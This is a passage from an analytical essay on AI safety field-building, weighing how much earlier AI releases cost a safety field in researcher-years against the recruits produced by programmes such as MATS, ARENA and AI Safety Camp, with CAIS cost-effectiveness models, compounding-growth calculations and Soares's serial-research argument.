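The investment method gives much larger numbers for whole companies. Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) lists a successful and careful AI company among the things that might help. In the comments, simeon_c, the creator of SaferAI, guessed that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had shortened the timeline by three to five months. He described this estimate as only vaguely quantitative.

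He based the estimate mainly on his belief that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. He thought that no other company had products at their level and that Google had not been a serious competitor for most of that time, so OpenAI could have waited longer between releases without Anthropic. He also thought competition from Anthropic had led to, or would soon lead to, two significant product features that would not otherwise have appeared.

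Karnofsky thought it was a big leap to assume that releasing a product some months earlier makes TAI arrive that many months earlier. The leading companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive if ChatGPT had come out later. An earlier release also draws government attention earlier, which offsets part of the loss for anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI down.

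simeon_c replied that an earlier release also brings money, talent and AI-assisted research forward, so the months gained on the product were a lower bound for the effect on TAI. This seems wrong unless the release also makes later progress permanently faster. If progress depends only on what has come before, moving one stage forward by three months moves every later stage forward by three months too. If it also depends on things with their own schedule, such as improvements in chips, the gain shrinks. Karnofsky made a similar point: nearly all the events that simeon_c listed would have happened before TAI anyway, so bringing each forward by three months shouldn't bring TAI forward by more than three.

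However, a new competitor might permanently speed up progress, which is a better argument for a large effect than the release dates are. In another forum discussion, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, one commenter thought that Anthropic's presence puts some pressure on OpenAI to release products with less care, and that this shortened timelines "at least a little", but not by very much.

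The table converts these guesses into the research that a field of 600 would lose, taking "a few days" to mean three to six.

| Action | Guess at the acceleration | Research lost, in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | a few days | 5 to 10 |
| ChatGPT's release, Christiano's guess | 1 to 4 weeks | 12 to 46 |
| ChatGPT's release, Habryka's guess | 8 to 16 weeks | 92 to 184 |
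| Anthropic's existence, simeon_c's guess | 3 to 5 months | 150 to 250 |

Even the largest loss is less than half a year of the field's work. A company that employs a hundred safety researchers who would not otherwise have been in the field would make up that loss in two and a half years, if the amount of research were all that mattered. It would take much longer if most of them would have done safety work elsewhere. This comparison also doesn't settle whether the loss should be counted against field-builders because their movement helped to start the company.

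### Lost days that come back

All these conversions assume that speeding up or slowing down AI progress by a day early on shifts the arrival of TAI by a day. Christiano doubted this. He argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an *overhang*, a gap between what AI systems can do and what people have noticed or paid for. People would have underestimated AI for longer and invested less. Once they realized what it could do, they would have invested heavily and made up most of the delay.

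How much of a delay is later made up depends on what limits AI progress. Suppose a company would have spent $1 billion on a training run this year and $4 billion on one next year, but spends only $500 million this year because it sees little demand. If investors are then impressed and still supply the full $4 billion next year, most of the delay disappears. If the company can't build data centres or obtain chips that quickly, its spending stays behind schedule and the delay lasts. Karnofsky considered two similar possibilities when discussing ChatGPT. Investment might follow AI systems' visible abilities, in which case the date of one release hardly matters, or it might need a certain amount of calendar time to build up after the first excitement. He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

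Claw-back also changes which part of the timeline is longer. If AI progress falls ten days behind and later makes up eight, the field gains ten days with weak systems and loses eight with strong ones. Christiano expected most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous. In general, if a fraction c of an early delay comes back and a late day is worth w early days, the delay helps only if

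c × w < 1.

If faster progress later makes up 80% of an early delay, the delay does harm on balance when a late day is worth more than 1.25 early days. For the same reason, Christiano preferred a world where training runs for TAI cost $10 billion to one where they cost $1 billion. If companies are already spending heavily by then, they have less room to increase spending suddenly.

The argument assumes that nobody uses the extra early time to prevent the later rush. A government that used that time to prepare licensing rules or limits on large training runs could make the delay last. But governments may not prepare until something alarms them. Christiano thought bringing a ChatGPT-style wake-up forward by a week might even be good. Habryka worried that the same wake-up had brought in Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the leading AI companies and likely to make regulation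 harder. Another commenter thought large firms might welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors.

Claw-back matters less for late delays, because competitors have less time to catch up before TAI arrives. For early actions it can be the largest correction. If four-fifths of ChatGPT's acceleration disappears before TAI, Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks shrink to roughly 11 to 22 days, and a field of 600 researchers loses 18 to 37 researcher-years instead of 92 to 184.

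## What an added researcher or dollar produces

If the guesses in the last section are right, releasing ChatGPT deprived a field of 600 safety researchers of between 12 and 184 researcher-years. A training programme can make up for that loss, but the price depends on how many of its graduates would not otherwise have done safety research and how much research each of them does. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, commissioned models that estimate both quantities for its own programmes and a few others.

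### Quality-adjusted research years

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a forum post from July 2023, defines the unit these models use, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community and at peak productivity. The scientist works in the present, stays in the AI profession, and studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with doctored inputs).

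Other work counts for more or less than this. An hour from a professor counts as ten hours from a scientist, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of one. CAIS gives research on trojans (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off in an AI model) ten times the relevance of adversarial robustness, and gives zero to topics that it thinks have little to do with safety. Over the 60 years after a programme starts, one participant produces

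QARYs = type × ability × ∫ (time spent × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt.

The modellers calculate this for each participant with and without the programme, add up the differences, and divide the total by the cost in millions of dollars.

One of the student programmes pays stipends to undergraduates who do safety research, on a budget of $50,000. The modellers initially gave each student a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They assumed that those who did would study adversarial robustness for 58 years, and would have studied something irrelevant without the programme. Each student is therefore worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. On these assumptions, the stipends produce 28 QARYs in total, which implies about 24 students.

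The modellers then replaced the 2% with estimates of how likely the students were to pursue safety seriously, enter a leading PhD programme and find a research job. This raised the total to 130 QARYs, partly because a 1% chance of a professorship counts as much as a 10% chance of a scientist's job. Estimates of relevance raised it to 900, while adjusting for ability barely changed it because the modellers rated these students as about average. Finally, they allowed for lower productivity early in a career, for people who leave AI, and for a 20% annual discount on later research, which cut the total to 17 QARYs, or 340 per $1 million.

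The same steps give a more surprising result for a social event at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It cost $5,200 and drew about 300 people, a rough count of everyone who stayed longer than five minutes. The modellers didn't expect anyone to change career. They assumed that attendees would shift their research very slightly towards topics CAIS favours, raising its average relevance by about 0.05. They also counted the average attendee as about 2.2 scientists, since many were professors. Over 60 years this gives

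300 × 2.2 × 0.05 × 60 ≈ 2,000 QARYs.

Adjusting for productivity, leaving and time reduces this about 14-fold, to a published figure of 150. Each attendee is therefore worth half a QARY and costs about $15.

For comparison, the modellers included two baselines in which a donor simply pays someone to work on trojans.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
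| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
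| NeurIPS safety social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The modellers described most of the inputs as second-hand guesses made after a moment's thought, and they had not discussed the Atlas figures with Atlas's main organisers. They also pointed out that socials are hard to scale, so nobody could spend $1 million on them and get 29,000 QARYs.

### Which weights decide the ranking

Cost per participant matters most. The social event cost about $15 per person, compared with $200 for the workshop and $300 for the prize contest, while Atlas costs roughly $80,000 per student. Researcher type also matters, since the average participant in some of the professional programmes counts for about seven times as much as in others. The student group benefits from including PhD students, who will do research sooner than undergraduates.

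The relevance of the research topic could matter more than either. The modellers thought two plausible views of relevance could produce results that differ by a factor of a thousand. They replaced the trojan contest with a slightly cheaper one on power aversion, the problem of keeping AI systems from seeking power, which CAIS considers ten times as relevant as trojans. The benefit rose from 26 QARYs to 490, although they assumed in both cases that only 2% of the researchers' later work would change topic.

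In the comments on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a reader could not see how one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 QARYs. One of the modellers confirmed that the baseline scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic with ten times the standard relevance. Multiplying these gives 100, which discounting and productivity reduce to 84. Most of the students have an ability of about one. If the scientist's ability were also average, the baseline would fall to 17 QARYs per $1 million, lower than even the MLSS summer course. Another reader looked for the tenfold ability in the published code, found every ability setting equal to one, and asked where the ten came from. It must enter the calculation somewhere, because without it the scientist's year would be worth only 8.4 QARYs.

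Others asked what the relevance figures were based on. A modeller explained that people with experience of each programme had guessed which topics participants would study with and without it, and that CAIS had then judged each topic's relevance. The modeller called this far from perfect and wanted future evaluations to survey participants before and after the programme. The reader who had asked replied that the method turns intuitions into decisions but gives outsiders little reason to share those intuitions. That seems right, particularly for the social, where the whole result depends on a small shift in research that nobody observed.

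The time discount changes the totals much more than the ranking. It accounts for most of the final reduction, which is about 14-fold for the professional programmes, 20-fold for the student group, 50-fold for the stipends and the summer course, and 70-fold for Atlas, whose participants are youngest. At a low enough discount rate, some student programmes would rank above some professional ones.

The discount also affects how much a year of timeline is worth. The modellers chose 20% because research topics often grow exponentially at first, so early work can shape a field while it is small and draw others into it. They guessed that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, would have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. At this rate, a year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now. The last year before TAI is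 then worth very little. In a field that stays at 600 with ten years left, that year is worth 12% of a present one, and a researcher's ten years are worth four present ones. A year of timeline is therefore worth

600 × 0.12 / 4 = 18 researchers,

compared with 60 in the linear model. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because the AI systems available for study become more like the dangerous ones, gets about 120. The modellers acknowledged that people disagree about this.

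### The cost of one more researcher

A simpler approach is to count new researchers without assessing their quality. Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research did this for AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams with a mentor. The camp's organisers paid $10,000 for the assessment, and Arb's directors had attended the camp.

Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 participants from three online camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal, but only about a tenth of all participants answered. If the camp was pivotal for nobody who didn't answer, the rate is 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin estimated the rate at 5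 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

With 100 participants a year and a budget between $60,000 and $300,000, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. If only 1.6% of participants become researchers, the cost at the larger budget is nearly $190,000 each. There was no comparison group, and the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight participants who moved into the field might have done so anyway.

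One commenter estimated that if a new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years of quality-adjusted work, $1 million buys 333 research years. A reader replied that this was much too optimistic by CAIS's standards, because some recruits would become engineers and, with the 20% annual discount, even an endless career is worth only five present years. In the revised estimate, half the recruits become scientists, the others are not counted, and ten years of work is worth about four and a half present years, so $1 million buys 75 research years. A three-year wait before newcomers start work would roughly halve that.

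These estimates fall further if TAI is only three years away:

| Assumptions, at $30,000 per recruit | Ten years of work each | TAI in three years |
|---|---|---|
| No discount, everyone counts fully | 333 | 100 |
| 20% discount, half become scientists | 75 | 41 |
| The same, with a three-year wait before starting | 38 | 0 |

None of these figures is directly comparable with the CAIS results. Ten years of research equals ten QARYs only if the topic is as relevant as adversarial robustness. If the recruits worked on trojans, CAIS would count each year as ten QARYs, so the 17 QARYs from the undergraduate stipends equal less than two years of an average scientist's work on trojans.

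The estimates also leave out the researchers' pay. Holton and Yagudin estimated that a safety researcher costs $80,000 a year, based on the records of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that supports many independent researchers. If the donors who pay $30,000 to recruit someone also pay for ten years of work, the total is $830,000, and $1 million buys 12 research years. If they pay for three years, $1 million buys 11. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* gives a similar figure, roughly 10 person-years per $1 million, covering both career changes and independent research. Holton and Yagudin pointed out that recruiting looks like a bargain only if companies, universities or governments pay the recruits afterwards. At their prices, the 60 recruits who match a year of timeline in the linear model would cost $1.8 million to find and $48 million to employ for ten years.

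### Recent figures from training programmes

In November 2025, Kidd, answering for MATS in the forum thread *What would your organisation do with extra funding?*, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. MATS's twelve-week summer 2026 programme offers fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals, travel and a research manager.

If new MATS fellows go into AI safety at the same 80% rate as earlier alumni, and none would have done so without the program, each additional safety researcher costs $51,000. If three-quarters of those who enter the field would have done so anyway, the cost is $204,000. In its reply to Holton and Yagudin, MATS argued that much of its value comes from making people competent sooner, since many fellows might have entered the field regardless. Starting one person a year sooner adds one researcher-year. Even if every additional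 fellow gained a full year, $1 million would buy only about 25 researcher-years.

Placement rates also depend on who a programme asks and when. For a 2024 extension programme, MATS reported that 61% of participants were working full-time on AI safety within five months, while 17% had not found a job by that December. In its analysis of a 2025 survey answered by 123 alumni, MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

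ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for safety work, reported on the 26 people who completed it in June 2026. Six had full-time safety jobs lined up, all offered before the course began. Six others were in hiring processes, two of which came about because of the course. Participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks, so the course saved them 4.6 weeks each, or 2.3 years across all 26. The course may also influence careers later, since participants' average confidence that technical safety was right for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10.

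Some people would pay much more for a new researcher than these programmes spend. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* collected usable answers from 50 people with experience in alignment. Their median value for one more technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS was $125,000, about three times what an additional MATS fellow now costs. But the question was about a typical graduate, and one commenter pointed out that the last person admitted is usually worse. The commenter added that somebody has already funded the courses and months of reading that most fellows complete before they start. A MATS staff member thought the difference in quality was small, because mentors look for different things and rarely compete for the same applicants.

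The point about earlier costs applies to most programmes. One participant in AI Safety Camp described going on to two rounds of MATS, taking an introductory course along the way, and then living on a research grant. Three programmes could each report this person as a success, but the field gained only one researcher. A donor who wanted to produce another might have to pay for every stage.

### Starting a year later

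Field-building also uses the time of people who could do safety work themselves. In a forum discussion about whether to spend a year on community-building before starting a career in AI policy, one participant thought the delay would reduce a person's lifetime impact by 10 to 20%. The participant assumed that transformative AI was 20 years away and that the person would be promoted about four times by then, tripling their impact each time.

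Another commenter objected to the fixed date because TAI might arrive later, when the person would be at their most productive. The commenter instead assumed a 5% chance of TAI each year, which puts the median arrival 13 to 14 years away, and productivity growth of 30% a year, up to 100 times the starting level. On these assumptions, a one-year delay reduces the person's expected output by 6.6%, or by 6.8% if their career lasts forty years. Most of the loss comes from postponing all the person's work by a year, during which there is a 5% chance that TAI arrives. The rest is a year of peak productivity lost to retirement. With a 2% annual chance of TAI for the first ten years and 7% after that, the loss is about 8%.

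A year of community-building is then worthwhile if it adds at least 6.6% of a comparable career, or roughly one comparable recruit for every fifteen people who spend a year on it. This threshold rises quickly as timelines shorten. If the chance of TAI were 20% a year, the delay would reduce the person's impact by at least a fifth.

### Research, risk and side effects

These estimates don't measure how much an added researcher lowers the probability of a catastrophe. The CAIS modellers considered estimating that directly, but thought it would require strong assumptions about how research leads to safety. They also acknowledged that their unit gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders.

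Most of the estimates also leave out the possible harm from added researchers advancing AI capabilities. The lowest relevance in the CAIS models is zero, so a graduate who goes on to make AI more powerful counts the same as one who studies something harmless. Holton and Yagudin say they assume that more safety research is good and that the camp does no harm. Harm is hard to rule out because safety and capabilities work often require the same skills. ARENA says the skills it teaches are also useful for general AI development, and it tries to select people who are likely to choose safety.

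How much this omission matters depends on whom the programmes recruit. If 30,000 people advance AI equally, a safety field of 600 loses about 0.02 researcher-years per year to each of them. If AI Safety Camp turned 90 of its 100 annual participants into such capabilities researchers, the field would lose 1.8 researcher-years each year, still less than it gained from the five to ten new safety researchers. But a single graduate as influential as Christiano guessed he had been at OpenAI would deprive the field of about seven researcher-years, roughly what that year's new safety researchers produce in their first year.

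## What an early recruit is worth when recruits bring recruits

The estimates so far have left out the people whom recruits bring into the field. Someone who joins a small field may teach a course, supervise students or talk friends into joining, and the people they attract may do the same. If this continues for long enough, one early recruit leads to dozens of later researchers, and a handful of such recruits can make up for a lost year.

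### Two rates for a growing field

Suppose the safety field has R0 researchers now and grows at a continuous rate g, so that it has R0 × e^(gt) researchers after t years. When TAI arrives, T years from now, it has R0 × e^(gT). Extra time at that point therefore supplies R0 × e^(gT) researcher-years per year. A recruit who attracts nobody supplies T researcher-years, so the exchange rate is

E = R0 × e^(gT) / T.

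A *compounding recruit* brings in others at the same rate as the rest of the field. After t years, this recruit and everyone who joined because of them number e^(gt) people. Between now and TAI they supply

∫ e^(gt) dt = (e^(gT) − 1) / g

researcher-years, which makes the exchange rate

E = g × R0 / (1 − e^(−gT)).

The table shows two cases with g = 0.25, or growth of 28% a year, which is faster than the 21% in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The figures are illustrative calculations, not published estimates. Like the linear model, they assume that only the total amount of research matters.

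| | 600 researchers, ten years before TAI | 10 researchers, twenty years before TAI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers when TAI arrives | 7,310 | 1,484 |
| Researcher-years from a recruit who attracts nobody | 10 | 20 |
| Researcher-years from a compounding recruit | 45 | 590 |
| A year's worth in recruits who attract nobody | 731 | 74 |
| A year's worth in compounding recruits | 163 | 2.5 |

If recruits bring in more recruits, an extra year before TAI is worth roughly the number of people the field gains in its current year, which is about 150 for the field of 600 and two or three for the field of ten. The extra year lets the field gain those people and still have all its original time left, and adding the same number today has nearly the same effect. So in a field of ten, an action that brought in three such recruits would have been worthwhile even if it also brought TAI forward by a year.

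### The case for recruiting early

Matt Wage gave an early version of the multiplier argument in 80,000 Hours' *The haste consideration*. He thought most people could, in less than two years, persuade someone at least as effective as themselves to devote their life to doing good. Someone who did this and then stopped would achieve as much as someone who did nothing for two years and then worked for the rest of their life. This holds even if the late starter went on to recruit ten others, because an equally effective recruit would do the same. Wage concluded that the next two years of a person's life could plausibly matter more than all the later ones. If everyone recruited one such person every two years, one recruit would become more than a thousand people in twenty years.

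In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that research on a specific problem is usually worth more when the danger is close, because early researchers may choose the wrong risk or approach, or do something that better tools would later make easy. He found it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work that enlarged the field could be worth ten times as much. He thought one early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

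With g = 0.25, one person becomes a hundred in about 18 years. Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, so his multiplier was reasonable if growth lasted. With ten years left, one person becomes only 12, and with five years left, three or four.

Ord's argument about research also makes the last year more valuable. Suppose the value of research rises steadily over the ten years, so that work done now is worth a tenth of work done at the end. A year is then worth about 1,870 recruits who bring in nobody else, up from 731, or 291 who do bring in others, up from 163. The second figure rises less because most of the work that those recruits lead to also comes late.

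Whether work attracts more work can change which kind of safety work is more valuable. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work suited to AI arriving within 20 years with work suited to its arriving in the 50 years after that. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their guesses and used the medians. They thought early arrival 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, present work 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the total effort before a late arrival ten times as large. If extra work attracts no more work and returns diminish, preparing for early arrival is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable. If work compounds, the comparison depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. His colleagues thought people had done three times as much on the late one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so preparing for late arrival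 is more valuable. Cotton-Barratt doubted that growth could feed on itself indefinitely, and expected the truth to lie between the two results.

### How many people one recruit brings

If g is 0.25 and all growth comes from people already in the field, each researcher must bring in another about every four years. Direct evidence on this rate is hard to find. Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey asked people what had influenced them, which doesn't show how many others they later influenced.

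BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, provides a rough check. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now have full-time safety jobs. If its courses made each of them 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot is responsible for about 100 careers since 2021, or nearly three a year for each of its seven staff. The field could then sustain g = 0.25 if one recruit in eleven brought in as many people as a BlueDot employee and the others attracted nobody. But the 10% is a guess, and at 2%, nearly half of all recruits would have to bring in that many. The 1,000 is also close to McAleese's total for the entire field in 2025, so either he missed many people or 80,000 Hours uses a much broader definition of a safety job.

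The survey suggests that a few people and organisations have most of the influence. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 25% of the 329 respondents listed a university group among their four most important influences, 20% listed 80,000 Hours, and 11% listed the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. An average researcher probably brings in far fewer people than the organiser of a successful university group. Most recruits don't become organisers, even when a programme trains them to. According to 80,000 Hours, most participants in Kairos's fellowship for university group organisers have so far gone on to research roles.

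People who do recruit may also run out of candidates. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, a forum reply to Wage nine years later, observes that recruiting one's best friends is much easier than recruiting other friends, and that recruiting becomes even harder after leaving university. It suggests that some students should spend only about a month on recruiting, and others a year.

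Whether recruits keep bringing people in matters most over long periods. Suppose each recruit brings in one other person after two years and then nobody else. Over ten years, the resulting chain supplies 30 researcher-years, compared with 45 from a compounding recruit. Over twenty years, it supplies 110, compared with 590. The earliest recruits are therefore enormously valuable only if they, or the people they recruit, keep bringing people in for decades.

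### Growth from outside the field

A field can grow for reasons other than recruits bringing in more recruits. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, warned that if a new technology, political events or a related movement supplies much of the growth, an extra member today has a much smaller long-term effect. ChatGPT is an obvious candidate for such an outside cause. McAleese's count of people in AI policy, governance and advocacy starts to grow faster around 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. But recruiting programmes were expanding in the same period, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much each contributed.

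Suppose outside events cause half of the growth, so each recruit attracts only 0.125 people a year. An early recruit to the field of 600 then leads to 20 researcher-years instead of 45, and matching a year of timeline takes 367 such recruits. In the field of ten, the number of recruits needed rises from 2.5 to 17, so halving recruits' contribution to growth makes an early recruit there less than a sixth as valuable.

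If recruits attract nobody and all growth comes from outside, a year is worth 731 recruits, provided that the field grows with the calendar. If it grows in response to AI progress instead, an acceleration today can remove a year at the field's present size. The loss is then 600 researcher-years instead of 7,310, and a year is worth only 60 recruits, the same as in the linear model. If AI progress speeds up evenly over the whole decade, the field loses an average year, worth 268 recruits. Outside growth therefore lowers the value of a recruit, but it may lower the value of a year even more.

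### Arriving earlier or being added for good

Many recruits would have joined later anyway. For the field of 600 with ten years left, the table compares someone who joins two years early with someone who would otherwise never have joined.

| Recruit | Researcher-years added | Recruits needed to match a year |
|---|---|---|
| Would never have joined, and compounds | 45 | 163 |
| Would never have joined, and attracts nobody | 10 | 731 |
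| Arrives two years early, and compounds | 19 | 381 |
| Arrives two years early, and attracts nobody | 2 | 3,655 |

When recruits bring in other recruits, one who arrives early still adds 19 researcher-years, because the people they attract in the first two years are permanent additions who attract others. Most of this gain disappears if those people would have joined two years later anyway.

Accounts from people in the field suggest that programmes often bring in people who would have joined later anyway. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes testimonials chosen to show how programmes change careers. Even among these, Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance, guessed that people at Oxford had led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner than she otherwise would have. Julian Hazell, another grantmaker, thought he would probably have found his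 way into AI governance without the grant and fellowship that helped him. Others gave their programmes much more credit. Adam Kaufman, of the safety research organisation Redwood Research, thought he probably wouldn't have seriously considered a safety career without a community of people planning such careers.

In a MATS survey, 78% of responding alumni said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. *MATS alumni impact analysis* also reports that 10% thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a critical review, objects that the survey had no comparison group and a response rate of only 46%. It also notes that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have found another way into research, but they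 might also have taken longer or done worse work, so their willingness to go unpaid doesn't show that MATS made no difference to them.

### When the field runs out of places

The same distinction applies to the field as a whole. If it will eventually reach a size that recruiting can't change, an early recruit only helps it get there sooner. Cotton-Barratt gives a formula for this:

benefit = (eventual size − present size) × time gained.

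His example is a movement of 10,000 people that gains ten a day and will stop growing at 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by a day, which adds 90,000 person-days of work, or about 25 years per recruit. If the movement will stop at 20,000 people, each recruit adds only 2.5 years. He cautioned that these figures probably overstate the benefit, because signing up people who were about to join doesn't create more people at earlier stages of interest.

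If the field of 600 stops growing after five years because there are no more jobs, it levels off at about 2,090 people. Each compounding recruit brings the field's growth forward by 1/150 of a year, which adds (2,090 − 600) / 150, or about 10 researcher-years, instead of 45. The last year is also worth less, because it contains 2,090 researcher-years instead of 7,310. The exchange rate therefore rises only from 163 to 210 recruits, so a slowdown weakens the case for recruiting early much less than the fall in each recruit's value suggests.

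*How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* predicts that growth of this kind will level off. It reports that the effective altruism movement, from which many AI safety researchers came, grew by more than 50% a year around 2010 but only about 10% a year by 2018–2020, and it claims there are similar patterns in AI safety. McAleese's later counts don't support the claim about AI safety. His total for the field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, though the later count included more organisations.

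Training places are already scarce. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 round of MATS, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. If the number of places is fixed, one more applicant does not add a researcher, though the programme may select a slightly better one. *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* acknowledges the criticism that such programmes produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs, and replies that some alumni projects are attracting funding and hiring.

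A recruit who creates jobs or supervises others makes room for more researchers instead of only adding to the number of applicants. For example, Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the AI testing organisation he founded, would not exist without MATS, where he developed its research plan and found its first staff. McAleese counted 19 technical researchers at Apollo in 2025. Organisers are also scarce. IAPS, an AI policy organisation, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it.

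Other limits would remain even with more places. In a 2017 foreword to his article, Cotton-Barratt wrote that doubling a movement's size may add much less than double the value, because larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination. He thought some problems might need only a small community of people very well placed to work on them.

### Recruits who choose other work

Recruits also don't always do what the recruiter hoped. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* argues that many people who joined effective altruism kept their old priorities when its leaders changed theirs. A commenter replied that recruiting can still be worthwhile. If a year of recruiting produces two years of work and only a quarter of the recruits move to a cause ten times as important, they do half a year of work on the better cause, which is worth five years on the old one. The post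 accepted the logic but argued that recruits change their minds so little that recruiting is a poor way to prepare for better ideas.

People recruited into AI safety may do harm if they work on capabilities instead. If 30,000 people contribute equally to AI progress, each extra person-year of their work shortens the timeline enough that the growing safety field loses 0.24 researcher-years, about twelve times what a field that stays at 600 people would lose. A safety recruit who attracts nobody then makes up for about four capabilities recruits, and one whose recruits bring in more recruits makes up for about 18. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone from MATS guessed that one median safety researcher makes up for about 100 capabilities researchers, though ten would not be a crazy figure. The commenter added that eight MATS alumni work in safety for every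 one in capabilities, so MATS does well even if a safety researcher makes up for only four capabilities researchers.

A few influential people could still change this result. If a recruit brings TAI forward by four and a half days, as Christiano may have done at OpenAI, a field that reaches 7,310 people loses about 90 researcher-years. Making up for that would take two safety recruits who bring in others, or nine who don't. Capabilities recruits can also bring in others, for example by starting companies. If they do so as quickly as safety recruits, a safety recruit who brings in others makes up for only four of them instead of 18.

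## Research that more people cannot hurry

An exchange rate, even one in the hundreds, only makes sense if enough added researchers can make up for a lost year. They may not be able to if alignment depends on *serial research*, which more people cannot speed up because each step has to wait for the one before it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, illustrated this with a toy model in 2022, in reply to researchers who admit that their work advances AI capabilities but think it advances alignment more. In the model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year chunks. That would take 180 people five years or, more realistically in his view, 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four chunks that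 each take 25 consecutive years and cannot be sped up.

The four chunks can run in parallel, so 40 people could complete everything in 25 years, with four on the long chunks and 36 on the rest. A 41st person would save no time. If TAI is 26 years away, the field has one year to spare. An action that brings TAI forward by two years makes success impossible, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. In the linear model, a field of 600 could make up for the same loss with 50 more people.

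Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives the formula: if a fraction p of a job can run in parallel, N workers speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

With p = 0.9, even an unlimited number of workers cannot speed up the job more than tenfold. In Soares's model the limit is fortyfold, because four people can share the serial part.

With just over 25 years left, no number of added researchers can make up for losing a year, so the exchange rate is infinite. Losing a year makes no difference with 40 years left, when the project still finishes, or with ten, when it fails anyway. In either case, a year is worth almost no added researchers if they do any good at all.

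### An unknown number of steps

Nobody knows how much serial work alignment needs. Suppose the work is equally likely to take any length of time from 10 to 40 years. The chance of finishing in T years is then (T − 10)/30, and each year lost within that range lowers that chance by about 3.3 percentage points. With 26 years left, the chance is 53%, and losing two years reduces it to 47%.

Converting this into a number of added researchers requires another guess. If doubling a field of 600 raised the chance of success by five percentage points, each added researcher would contribute 1/120 of a point, and a year would be worth 400 added researchers. If doubling the field raised the chance by only one point, a year would be worth 2,000.

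In general, losing a year lowers the chance of success by the probability that the serial work would have finished in exactly that year. Someone who is 80% sure that the work takes less than five years, and spreads the other 20% evenly from 10 to 40, loses only two-thirds of a percentage point per year. With the five-point guess, that is worth 80 researchers. For anyone who expects TAI within ten years, the original range of 10 to 40 years gives no chance of success, so losing a year makes no difference. One of Soares's readers argued similarly that if alignment needs decades of conceptual work, we are probably doomed, so people should bet that Soares is wrong.

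Ord also counted serial depth as a reason to start research early. He compared it to a skyscraper, whose builders can't start one storey before finishing the one below. But he was least certain of this factor among those he considered, and his business examples involved a couple of years at most. Soares took his examples from mathematics and physics. He doubted that anyone could have reached general relativity without spending years rebuilding the relevant concepts, and he thought fields often advance only when a new generation learns the old framework and then replaces it. If alignment needs three such rounds, he did not expect a field of any size to complete them in five years.

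### Researchers who don't stack

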